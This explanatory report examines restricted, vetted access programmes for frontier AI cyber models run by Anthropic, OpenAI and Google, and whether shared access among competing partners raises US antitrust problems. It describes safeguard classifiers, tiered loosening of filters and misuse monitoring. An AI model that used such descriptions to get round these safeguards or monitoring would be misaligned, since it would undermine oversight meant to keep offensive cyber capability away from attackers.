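# Shared restricted access to frontier AI models: governance and antitrust limits

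## Restricted AI models and the competition law that applies to shared use

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google usually sell their frontier models to anyone who will pay, through chat products, programming interfaces and cloud platforms. Since April 2026, however, developers have released some of the most capable models first, or only, to users they have approved. This is called restricted access, and a developer's rules and procedures for admitting users are its access programme. The organisations it admits, called partners, include large firms that compete with one another and a few that compete with the developer. Dealings among competitors are especially suspect under competition law (antitrust law, in American usage), so restricted access, which developers defend on security grounds,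 also raises a legal question.

### Why a developer withholds a model

The practice began with software flaws. Almost every large program contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider crash the machine, steal data or take control. Finding such flaws used to take rare expertise. Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, found thousands of previously unknown ones in a few weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another, 16 years old, was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model chained several flaws to get from ordinary user access to complete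 control of the machine. Anthropic attributes these results to general skill at coding and reasoning, which suggests that a developer can't easily leave out the dangerous ability and keep the rest.

The same search can help a program's owner repair a flaw or an attacker exploit it, but the owner needs more time. The owner has to confirm the flaw, write a patch and get users to install it, and often has to wait for someone else to report the problem first. An attacker can skip these steps. If everyone received the model on the same day, attackers would have the advantage until the patches caught up. Restricted access is meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes this as a "window of time" before similar models reach the public or criminals. The window was bound to be short. In *Expanding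 Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

A developer could instead release the model to everyone with a filter on it, but a penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its own systems, types much the same requests as a criminal hacker. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for general release. A week later it released a model to the public with a filter. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), separate AI systems called classifiers watch the requests, and when one looks like cybersecurity work or touches biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answers instead. The classifiers also look for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The older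 model answered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic admitted that the filter would catch harmless requests too. Anthropic had made its safeguards strong by giving up some precision, which most affects security professionals, because their ordinary work looks like an attack. For them it kept a restricted version of the same model, Claude Mythos 5, with the cyber filter lifted.

In April, the restricted customers had a more capable model than anyone else could buy. From June, they had the same underlying model as the public, but without a filter that interferes with one kind of work. That difference hardly matters to a bank drafting reports, though it may be most of the value of restricted access for a firm that sells security testing.

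Some critics doubt that the danger is real. Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, recalls that OpenAI first held back GPT-2 as possibly too dangerous, and that the large-scale harms never came. She reports a suspicion that the alarm over Mythos is also marketing. The OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws are hard to dismiss as marketing, since they were real and the maintainers have patched them. But they don't show how many organisations should have had the model, or which ones.

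### April to December 2026

The public first heard of Mythos in March, when Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft blog post calling the model "far ahead" of any other in cyber capabilities, as Fortune (2026) reported. The main events since then are these:

- 7 April: Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to eleven named organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It had no plan to make that model generally available.
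- 2 June: Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications.
- 9 June: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with its safeguards and offered Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. Three days later it suspended access to both models under a US export control directive, which the government later lifted.
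- 26 June: OpenAI began a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models for a small group of partners.
- 6 October: Anthropic opened an enlarged Cyber Verification Program with three tiers of access, and said that Glasswing members would move into the tier for the riskiest work.

Unlike the other releases, OpenAI's was restricted at the US government's request, according to the company's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). OpenAI said that it was starting with a small group, had told the government who was taking part, and meant to release the models generally within weeks. It objected to making this arrangement a lasting default because that would keep the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. However, OpenAI had already sorted its security customers with the earlier GPT-5.5, giving researchers and organisations it had vetted a version with fewer guardrails, according to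 Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*.

Anthropic's restriction has lasted longer, though it has loosened. Since August, some customers who cannot prompt Mythos have been able to get the results of its scans, such as a suggested patch. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, even individual researchers can apply for the lowest tier. But the division between approved and ordinary users remains. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest Mythos goes only to vetted organisations, and its public counterpart, Fable 5.2, is the same underlying model. Anthropic introduced the restriction as a head start for some customers, but they now look more like a permanent class. This matters legally because a standing exclusion can affect a market very differently from a delay of a few months.

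### Google as partner, reseller and rival

Google's position shows why shared use interests competition lawyers. As a launch partner in Glasswing, Google uses Mythos to find flaws in its own software. It also resells Mythos to approved customers through its cloud platform, and it develops Gemini, a family of frontier models that competes with Claude.

Two of these relationships are ordinary commerce, in which Anthropic supplies a product and Google uses it or passes it on, but the companies' rivalry complicates them. If the two companies, already in regular contact over Mythos, reached an understanding about how long each would hold back its next model, that would be an output restraint, an agreement among competitors to produce or release less, or later. Anthropic's announcement describes no such agreement. In it, Anthropic does invite other AI companies to help set industry standards, and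 whether that is harmless depends largely on what the standards cover.

Google also competes with other Glasswing partners. Apple, Google and Microsoft all make web browsers, and partners are expected, as far as they are able, to share information and best practices with each other. Other browser makers are outside the programme. Singh worries that Google can secure its products early while competing firms have to wait, and that those firms will look less safe when the model becomes public.

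### What US law prohibits

The main American competition statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Section 2 prohibits monopolising a market, or attempting or conspiring to do so. Courts read section 1 as banning only unreasonable restraints, because every contract restrains somebody and a literal reading would forbid a great deal of normal business. The U.S. Supreme Court restated this reading in *Ohio et al. v. American Express Co. et al* (2018) and set out how judges decide which restraints are unreasonable.

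Section 1 applies only where there is an agreement, which need not be in writing. It does not cover unilateral conduct, where a firm decides something by itself. In *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League*, a 2010 case about football teams that licensed their trademarks jointly, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that agreements are treated more strictly because they deprive the market of the independent centres of decision-making that competition depends on. The Court added that a limit on joint action leaves a vast amount of business conduct unaffected.

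An access programme can involve both unilateral decisions and agreements. If Anthropic turns an applicant away on its own judgement, the refusal is unilateral. If it does so because existing partners asked it to and it agreed, there is an agreement and section 1 applies. The two refusals would look the same from outside. Anthropic's contract with each partner is also an agreement, so a court could examine its terms under section 1 even if Anthropic alone chose the partner.

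Unilateral conduct falls under section 2, which is harder to violate. Being large, or even being the only seller, isn't an offence. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The Antitrust Laws*, a monopoly is unlawful when a firm has market power and got it or kept it by suppressing competition rather than competing on the merits. A claim against Anthropic under this section would have to account for how quickly competitors caught up. On 26 June, eleven weeks after Glasswing began, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of cyber skill. One test doesn't define a market, but this result is evidence against a monopoly.

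A horizontal agreement is between firms that compete with each other, and a vertical agreement is between a supplier and its customer. Google and Anthropic could make either kind with each other, and which kind they made would largely determine how a court proceeded. Some horizontal agreements, such as those to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers, are per se illegal, which means a court condemns them without examining their actual effects or justification. Courts do this because experience shows that such agreements nearly always restrict competition and reduce output. Vertical agreements are almost never per se illegal.

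Everything else comes under the rule of reason, by which a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. In *American Express* both sides accepted a procedure with three steps:

1. The plaintiff must prove that the restraint has a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market.
2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendant must show a procompetitive rationale for the restraint.
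3. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that less anticompetitive means could reasonably achieve the same benefits.

Plaintiffs can fail at the start, as that case shows. The federal government and several states sued American Express over contract terms that stopped shops from steering customers towards other cards. The trial court found that the terms raised the fees shops paid. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this wasn't enough. It treated shops and cardholders as part of a single market for card transactions, and said the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the price of a transaction was above a competitive level or that the number of transactions, which grew by 30% between 2008 and 2013, had fallen.

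Each step is difficult to apply to a restricted model for a different reason. At the first step, an excluded browser maker would have to identify the market that was harmed, which might be the market for frontier models, for tools that find vulnerabilities, or for browsers. Each would require different evidence. The Court insisted on a defined market for vertical restraints but noted that it had sometimes done without a precise one in horizontal cases, so a plaintiff who can show an agreement among competitors has an easier first step. The second step is difficult for the developer because it is holding the model back for public safety, and a gain in safety isn't automatically a gain in competition. At the third step, the changes that Anthropic made after April could help either side. A plaintiff would argue that the filtered public release and the patch-only products prove that less restrictive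 options were available all along. Anthropic would answer that these took months to build, and that it eased the restriction as they became ready.

Both public enforcers and private parties can bring such a case. The public enforcers are the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, the Federal Trade Commission and the states, according to the Disruptive Competition Project's *Antitrust in 60 Seconds*. Violating section 1 can be a crime, with fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and up to ten years in prison for an individual (FindLaw, *15 U.S.C. § 1*). But the Justice Department generally brings criminal charges under section 1 only for per se offences such as price fixing, so a dispute about who may use a model would most likely be civil. Anyone injured by a violation can also sue for three times the actual damages, plus costs and attorneys' fees, according to FindLaw's *Antitrust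 Enforcement and The Consumer*. A security firm that proved a loss of $10 million from an unlawful exclusion would recover $30 million in damages. Partners therefore can't rely on friendly relations with the government for protection, because an excluded competitor can sue on its own.

Firms have had less guidance on how they may collaborate with competitors since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on the subject. The law firm Wiley wrote in *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* that the withdrawal had left a notable gap. In February 2026, about six weeks before Glasswing began, the two agencies asked for comments on possible new guidance, and the Justice Department listed information and data sharing among the topics.

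### Four views of shared access

Singh argues that an exclusive group of powerful users may restrain competition, both through what its members tell each other and as a group boycott, meaning an agreement among firms to refuse to deal with another firm or to deny it something it needs to compete. The opposing view is that a developer may lawfully choose its own customers for a dangerous product, and that supply contracts don't become a cartel just because the customers compete with each other. A third position is that competing developers need to make some security decisions together, such as when to delay a release, and won't risk doing so without an antitrust exemption. Others would have government or an independent body choose the users instead of the developer. In April, Anthropic wrote that an independent body might in the medium term be the ideal home for large cybersecurity projects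 of this kind, but it did not propose that such a body should choose who gets the model.

These views differ on several questions. In practice, does the developer decide on admission alone or together with firms already admitted? How large an advantage does access give a partner over excluded competitors, and how long does it last before similar models are on general sale? What may competing partners tell each other about the flaws they find, and about their products and plans? Can a benefit to public security justify a restraint on competition, or does that require a statute? Would the answers change under European or British law, which the programmes must also satisfy?

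## How the access programmes are run

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each run an access programme for cybersecurity work, and each has published some of its rules. Most are partners' promises to the developer about who will use the model and for what. A few concern what partners do with one another, and these face closer scrutiny under competition law. The contracts behind the rules are private, so it isn't always clear which kind a rule is.

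### Project Glasswing

Several of the eleven launch partners that Anthropic named in April compete directly. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security software to much the same customers. The others were Apple, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic did not name the more than 40 other organisations. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate scheme, but the announcement included no application form for companies. Companies instead lobbied Anthropic for two months, according to Axios.

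Partners were to use Mythos Preview for defence. Anthropic expected them to search their own code for flaws, test compiled programs without looking at the source code, secure the devices on their networks and attack their own systems to find weaknesses. The further organisations could also scan open-source software, which helps everyone who runs it, including competitors. The limit to defence is fairly loose. Anthropic reported that by June many partners were using the model to check new software before release, and it counted rebuilding old programs in safer programming languages as a defensive task. An excluded competitor could fairly describe some of this as product development.

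Price was not much of a barrier. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for the preview period. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) and $125 per million output tokens. For Mythos 5.2, the current version, Anthropic charges approved customers $8 and $40, about a third as much.

Anthropic expected partners to share information and best practices with each other, and in June it reported that each member had begun doing so within weeks. It also promised a public report within 90 days on what it had learned and any fixes it could disclose. By 2 June it had published a first count of the flaws. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that a later count, in October, came from a survey of only some partners. Anthropic apparently depends on partners to tell it what they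 have found. In its June announcement, Anthropic did not mention the independent body it had suggested in April as a future home for such work.

Outsiders know even less about the 150 or so organisations that joined in June. Anthropic gave their industries and the number of countries, but no names. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access. Each newcomer had to meet security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic explained its choice of partners by saying that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by potential public harm favours large firms, even though competition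 isn't a criterion. A new browser with two million users would probably not qualify, however good its engineers, while the market leaders would.

Anthropic also wrote that the June expansion followed several weeks of "close collaboration" with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. That phrase could matter in a lawsuit, but the announcement doesn't make clear what the partners did. They may only have told Anthropic how they were coping with the large number of flaws, which would be harmless. But if they advised on whom to admit next, they had a say in whether their own competitors got access, and a refusal would no longer be clearly unilateral.

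### The Cyber Verification Program

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, as the journalist Anamarija Pogorelec reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Before then, the program had a single level of access and covered the Opus and Sonnet models but not Mythos. In September Anthropic told one applicant, Fintable, in an approval notice titled *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), that the safeguards would no longer block activities such as basic penetration testing by default. The approval covered one account, and Fintable would have to apply separately for any others.

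The merged programme has three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Anthropic sets these terms for them:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming and ranking flaws | Adds authorised penetration testing and writing exploits | Adds authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
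| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Approval matters because the safeguards on Anthropic's public models "block most cyber work" (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026), and the choice of tier matters nearly as much. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. Without approval, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. They stopped 46 under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access, where the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. Defense Access is meant to exclude this kind of work, so the result isn't a fault in that tier. But a penetration-testing firm approved only for Defense Access would be barely better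 off, for its main business, than a firm with no approval.

Applicants for Defense Access must prove their identity, describe their security work and accept the terms. Red Team Access requires more evidence. A testing firm can qualify with a professional accreditation, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident response teams), or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known flaws. A smaller firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, public information about its services, and a redacted report or client reference. In-house teams have separate criteria. The criteria are fairly objective, though meeting them doesn't guarantee approval. They also leave newcomers a way in, since even a start-up a few months old may have a CVE credit.

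Specialized Access is narrower than Red Team Access. An applicant must show that it is authorised to test critical systems and list the work it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic then reviews the application with the US government. Anthropic tells most operators of critical infrastructure that they don't need this tier, but existing Glasswing members move into it without a new review for the models they already use. A software company that Anthropic admitted in April may therefore have access that a very similar company would not qualify for today, which supports the argument that Glasswing gave its first members a lasting privilege.

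The caps make it harder for a large partner to spread the less guarded model through its whole engineering department. An organisation may add only people from the team it named in its application, and every administrator counts towards the limit. If an organisation using Anthropic's API exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within it. Even so, 25 people directing automated agents can do a great deal of work.

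Partners also have to secure their own accounts. Defense Access requires multi-factor login and access keys that the customer replaces at least every seven days. From 15 December it will require a login method that resists phishing and will no longer allow long-lived keys. Anthropic also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and controls on outgoing network traffic for Red Team Access, and single sign-on and malware protection for Specialized Access. A bank probably already has most of this, but a five-person testing firm may have to buy it.

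Anthropic requires data retention, for 30 days by default with Mythos models, so that it can monitor for misuse. Customers that already have an exemption can keep it for internal work. Anthropic is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will keep prompts and responses in the customer's own cloud storage and run automated monitoring there. Until then, Anthropic holds a 30-day record of the security work of any partner without an exemption, which is more sensitive when the partner is also a competitor.

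A refused applicant can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence, and in the meantime keeps access to the public models and any lower tier it qualified for. The rules provide no appeal to anyone outside Anthropic. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. This condition gives partners some protection, but Anthropic decides whether a violation has happened and how to respond.

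### Security vendors and cloud resellers

By default, a partner may use the programme only on its own code, products and infrastructure. A security firm that wants to use it for clients needs a second approval for each service or product. Anthropic accepts two kinds of offering. In a managed service, the firm's staff run the model and the client gets only finished work that the staff have reviewed. In a constrained product, customers use something the firm has built for defensive work but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for any other product, such as one that lets customers prompt the model. It can remove a firm that serves customers without approval.

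Anthropic explained its reasoning in August, when it wrote that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to the model and can steer it towards harm. Someone who receives only a suggested patch has much less room to do that. This is a sensible security argument, but it also affects competition, because Anthropic sells its own scanner, Claude Security, which now runs on Mythos 5.2. In Anthropic's favour, Claude Security is subject to the same limit, returning findings and suggested fixes without giving customers the model itself. But a vendor with a rival scanner has to tell Anthropic, a competitor, what its product does, who uses it and how customers interact with it, and then wait for permission to sell it.

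A customer can use the programme through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but it applies to Anthropic, in Anthropic's portal, and then links its cloud account. The cloud company doesn't choose who gets in, but it can affect how access works. On Google's Agent Platform, the customer has to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model. Amazon's Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety warnings, which Anthropic normally requires, so only organisations with a retention exemption can use the programme there.

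Customers with a committed Anthropic contract who want Mythos through a cloud company also accept a private offer in that company's marketplace. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are therefore likely to know which of their cloud customers have Mythos, and some of those customers compete with them in other businesses. Nobody has published what the cloud companies' staff may do with this knowledge, or whether they keep it from colleagues who build competing products.

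### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's programme is older than Glasswing and, unlike Glasswing, focused first on individuals. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited arrangement for organisations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and the programme is now called Daybreak Trusted Access.

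OpenAI's Blue tier is for defensive work such as malware analysis and checking patches, and its Red tier is for advanced testing and vulnerability research. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results from an internal OpenAI test of requests for advanced work, such as building chains of exploits. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, and the same model under Blue completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers only under Red, completed 95.0%. As with Anthropic's tiers, the lower tier is of little use to a firm whose business is attacking systems on a client's behalf.

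In August, OpenAI offered both tiers, Blue and Red, to approved individuals as well as organisations. It now takes applications for Red only from organisations, though it has made exceptions for some individuals. It has also added a step above Red, a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Blue loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol, but only Red loosens them on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. An independent researcher who can't get Red, even one OpenAI knows well, therefore works with full safeguards on OpenAI's latest models.

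OpenAI's published criteria are looser than Anthropic's. OpenAI weighs identity and trust checks, risk, the intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It could use the last criterion to justify nearly any decision, such as preferring a small team that maintains a vital library to a rich customer, or a famous vendor to an unknown one. A refused applicant would find it hard to prove that OpenAI had applied the criterion unfairly. OpenAI states that a contract or purchase alone won't guarantee access. The rules provide no appeal and, unlike Anthropic's, set no date for reapplying.

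OpenAI monitors use and asks for legal attestations, and its approval does not include zero data retention. Partners may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not resell access or build it into anything their customers use. In June OpenAI wanted organisations to reserve their whole account for internal security work. It now lets them limit the loosened safeguards to particular internal projects, which is easier for a company that also runs a public product on OpenAI's models.

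OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), published on 22 June, introduced a separate partner programme for security vendors. Members can use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in the products and services they sell, but their customers do not get direct access to the model. The programme launched with more than two dozen companies, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne and Fortinet, which sell competing products. OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program* allows vendors to embed the model in a product that returns limited outputs or have their own staff run it for clients. Anthropic makes much the same division. Submitting an interest form does not guarantee a place or access to a model. Some vendors belong to both OpenAI's programme and Glasswing, so losing one supplier would not necessarily leave them without a strong model.

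### Google's Fairwind Program

Google followed later, in July, when Google DeepMind (2026) announced a limited pilot of a cybersecurity model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, for governments and trusted partners. The Fairwind Program started on 2 September with a newer model and more than 650 partners, Google vice president Four Flynn wrote in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026). Google prioritises governments, operators of critical infrastructure and what it calls core technology platforms. Partners can use the model in CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and repairing flaws. Any Google Cloud customer can also run CodeMender with public models.

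Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* limits partners to defensive work and academic research. Partners may give the model only to their own cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams, and may not share or resell it. They must track which employees use it and how. Google runs background checks on applicants' security history and ethical record, but it has not published what would disqualify an applicant. It promises a reply only to "eligible partners who meet our criteria".

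Customers apply for Google's security model through their Google Cloud account team, and Google directs anyone who isn't a customer to its instructions for becoming one. A company that buys its computing from Amazon may therefore have to open an account with Google Cloud, an Amazon competitor, before it can apply. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI makes applicants go through a cloud business of its own.

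### The programmes compared

The table sets out the published terms. "None published" means that the developer's public rules contain no such term, and private contracts may differ.

| | Project Glasswing (April to October) | Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak Trusted Access | Fairwind Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits | Anthropic, lately in collaboration with the US government | Anthropic, with the US government for Specialized Access | OpenAI | Google |
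| Published criteria | Harm that an attack on the organisation's code could cause; security requirements | Identity, type of work and account security; listed evidence for Red Team Access; proven need for Specialized Access | Identity and trust, risk, intended use, value to the wider security field | Priority groups; background check on security and ethics |
| Permitted uses | Finding and fixing flaws in own and open-source software | Set by tier; own systems unless Anthropic approves a customer service | Authorised defensive work and testing; internal only, with a separate programme for vendors | Defence and academic research; internal security teams only |
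| What the developer can see | Results that partners report | Prompts and responses, for 30 days by default with Mythos; details of any customer product | Use, through monitoring; no zero retention by default | Not published; partners track their employees' use |
| What partners share with each other | Information and best practices, as far as they are able | None published | Discoveries, as a hope | None published |
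| Recourse after refusal | None published | Reapply after seven days; keep any lower tier | None published | None published |

### Which terms run between competitors

Nearly all the commitments in the table are between one partner and one developer. CrowdStrike may promise Anthropic that it will protect its accounts, keep to approved uses and not pass the model on, but it owes none of this to Palo Alto Networks. These are vertical agreements. Many competitors have signed similar ones, but that does not by itself mean they have agreed anything with each other.

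The Glasswing sharing term is different because partners can carry it out only by talking to one another. OpenAI's version is weaker. In April it said only that it wanted participants to "share what they discover", which they could do by publishing a research paper. In June OpenAI also said it would work with its vendor partners on standards for safeguards, monitoring and preventing abuse. That puts competing security companies in the same discussion about rules for products they all sell. Such standards may do a lot of good, but unlike a seat cap, they involve horizontal coordination between competitors.

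Much of the evidence a court would want is still private. Anthropic has not released its Glasswing contracts, the full list of members or the security requirements for the June entrants. Vendors that build on Claude accept the Cyber Defender Partner Addendum, but the public rules give only its name. None of the three developers has published how many applicants it refused or why, so outsiders can't tell whether refusals fall more heavily on the developer's own competitors or on those of its partners.

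The Glasswing contracts matter most because Anthropic's public statement that partners "will" share information "to the extent they're able" could describe either a duty or a voluntary practice. If the contracts require sharing, each partner has promised a common supplier that it will exchange information with its competitors, and a plaintiff could cite that promise as evidence of a common plan. If they don't, a plaintiff would have to find out which partners shared what, and with whom.

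## The view that an exclusive group of users restrains competition

Although the Glasswing contracts are secret, Singh argues in *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the 'AI Avengers'* that the group may already be breaking section 1 of the Sherman Act. Singh is deputy director of the Thurman Arnold Project, an antitrust research group at the Yale School of Management, according to ProMarket's *Madhavi Singh*. She wrote the piece when the programme had only its first members. She describes a risk rather than a proven violation, and wants the Justice Department to review the arrangement.

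### Singh's argument

Singh calls Glasswing "clearly" a concerted action, the legal term for firms acting by agreement instead of separately. Anthropic's announcement supports this, since it described a project that "brings together" twelve organisations, including Anthropic. But a plaintiff also has to show what the firms agreed to do. Agreeing to use a model for defence is different from agreeing to keep a competitor from using it, and Singh moves from the first to the second with little argument.

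The partners, some forty powerful firms, are also exchanging technical data and best practices in private, and she fears they will start to behave alike in ways that hurt everyone outside the group. She writes of a "collective decision" to keep this information from outsiders. This exclusion is separate from Anthropic's control over who gets Mythos, because the partners themselves control much of what they learn from using it.

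Singh's third complaint is that outsiders lack the model itself, which puts small security firms at a disadvantage to CrowdStrike and small browser makers at a disadvantage to Google. She also worries that partners will use Mythos to improve the products they sell as well as to secure them, and the two uses are hard to distinguish.

She also couldn't tell how Anthropic had chosen the members. Meta and Oracle were missing, presumably because Anthropic didn't think they ran critical internet infrastructure, but it hadn't explained how it decided that. She notes that OpenAI was absent too, though this seems less significant because it had strong models and an access programme of its own. Anthropic has since given reasons for its choices in June and published criteria for the programme that replaced Glasswing, but it still hasn't explained why it picked those eleven launch partners.

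Finally, Singh suspects that security may be a pretext. She accepts that the risks are undeniable, but says large technology companies habitually cite privacy and security when they don't want to share something. A restriction can be profitable even when the danger is real. Axios pointed out in June that selective access let Anthropic and OpenAI keep hacking tools away from criminals and find a way to charge for them, at a time when both were considering going public.

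### Smaller security firms and AI developers

Some companies have made a similar case on commercial grounds. Simulint's *Would Palo Alto Exist in a Glasswing World?*, a post on the company's blog, argues that security firms used to differ mainly in how well they used their tools, and that access now sets them apart. According to Simulint, firms with access see new techniques early and can build them into products before anyone else understands them, a lead it expects to be hard to reverse.

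CrowdStrike's sales pitch lends this view some support. In May its chief technology officer, Elia Zaitsev, told the consultants and resellers who work with CrowdStrike that they would benefit from its access to frontier AI models, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Providing Massive 'Benefit' To Partners With Access To Frontier AI Models* (2026). CRN's *How CrowdStrike Is Helping The Industry To Withstand AI-Driven Vulnerability Deluge* reported that the company was at the time one of only two specialist security vendors in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes.

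But at the same event Zaitsev said that Opus 4.6, an older Claude model that anyone could buy, could already do "virtually everything that Mythos can do" with the right harness, meaning the prompts, tools and helper programs around a model. That statement would greatly help Anthropic's lawyers. However, Zaitsev had a reason to play up his own company's engineering, and a small vendor may not have a harness as good as CrowdStrike's. He also suggested that the newer models stood out most because their makers had deliberately loosened the guardrails for security work, and an excluded vendor doesn't get those looser guardrails.

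Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, raised the smaller developers' concern three weeks after Glasswing began. Its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026), signed by Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy, opposes any official guidance that would let entrenched firms collaborate in ways that exclude smaller competitors. The firm asked the agencies for safe harbours, rules that protect conduct from liability if stated conditions are met, but not for companies with market power in highly concentrated industries, which would face the ordinary rule of reason.

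Andreessen Horowitz didn't mention Glasswing, and it invests in the companies it speaks for. Unlike Singh, it regards the exchange of cybersecurity information as broadly good for competition and wants more of it protected. It would presumably object to a programme like Glasswing for leaving small developers out of the exchange, whereas Singh is uneasy about the exchange itself.

### What the group-boycott cases require

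Singh writes that Glasswing could be a concerted refusal to deal, or group boycott, and that this could be per se illegal. In the main precedents, competitors jointly controlled something that other firms wanted.

The oldest case is *United States v. St. Louis Terminal*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1912 and lawyers call *Terminal Railroad*. Twenty-four railway lines met at St. Louis, and none could pass through without a way across the Mississippi. Three competing systems had provided the crossing, two built around bridges and one around a ferry. A company set up by six railroads gained control of all three. By the time the government sued, fourteen railroads owned the company, and another could join only if every owner agreed.

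The Court held that this violated both section 1 and section 2. It also said that competitors may ordinarily build a shared facility and keep others out, since the others can usually build their own. The river, the hills and the cost made that impossible at St. Louis. A plaintiff who relies on *Terminal Railroad* must therefore prove that competitors jointly control the facility and that outsiders have no other reasonable way to do business.

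The U.S. Supreme Court's *Associated Press et al. v. United States* (1945) is easier on plaintiffs in one respect. The Associated Press was a news-gathering cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers. Its bylaws forbade members to supply news to non-members and let each member object when a local competitor applied to join. If a member objected, the applicant needed a majority vote of the members and had to make a large payment, which for a new morning paper in New York came to more than $1.4 million. If the applicant competed with no member, the board could admit it free of charge.

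The Associated Press argued that an owner may decide whom to sell to. The Court agreed that this is generally true of a single owner, but said that independent businesses may not join in a plan to reduce their competitors' opportunities. It found the bylaws unlawful on their face, without relying on their past effects. It was enough that a newspaper without the service was likely to be at a disadvantage, even though some managed without it.

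This precedent is less useful to Singh because the bylaws were so blatantly restrictive. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, declined to extend the case to the Hollywood Foreign Press Association. According to Syfert's *Associated Press v. United States*, a page that collects later rulings on the case, the court noted that the Associated Press had explicitly excluded competitors and forbidden its members to deal with outsiders. No published Glasswing term does either of these things.

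In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court made per se treatment harder to get. A buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers had expelled a member, Pacific Stationery, without an explanation or a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the same price but lost its yearly rebate, which had last been about $10,000. The Court refused to condemn the expulsion automatically because Pacific had not shown that the cooperative had market power or "exclusive access to an element essential to effective competition". Without that showing, the rule of reason applied.

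The opinion weakens two of Singh's points. Antitrust law doesn't require a joint venture to give reasons or a hearing, so unexplained membership criteria don't in themselves violate it. A claim of pretext falls under the rule of reason, where a court may infer a bad motive if an exclusion has little to do with the group's legitimate purpose. That inference requires evidence about the particular exclusion, not just a general suspicion of large technology companies.

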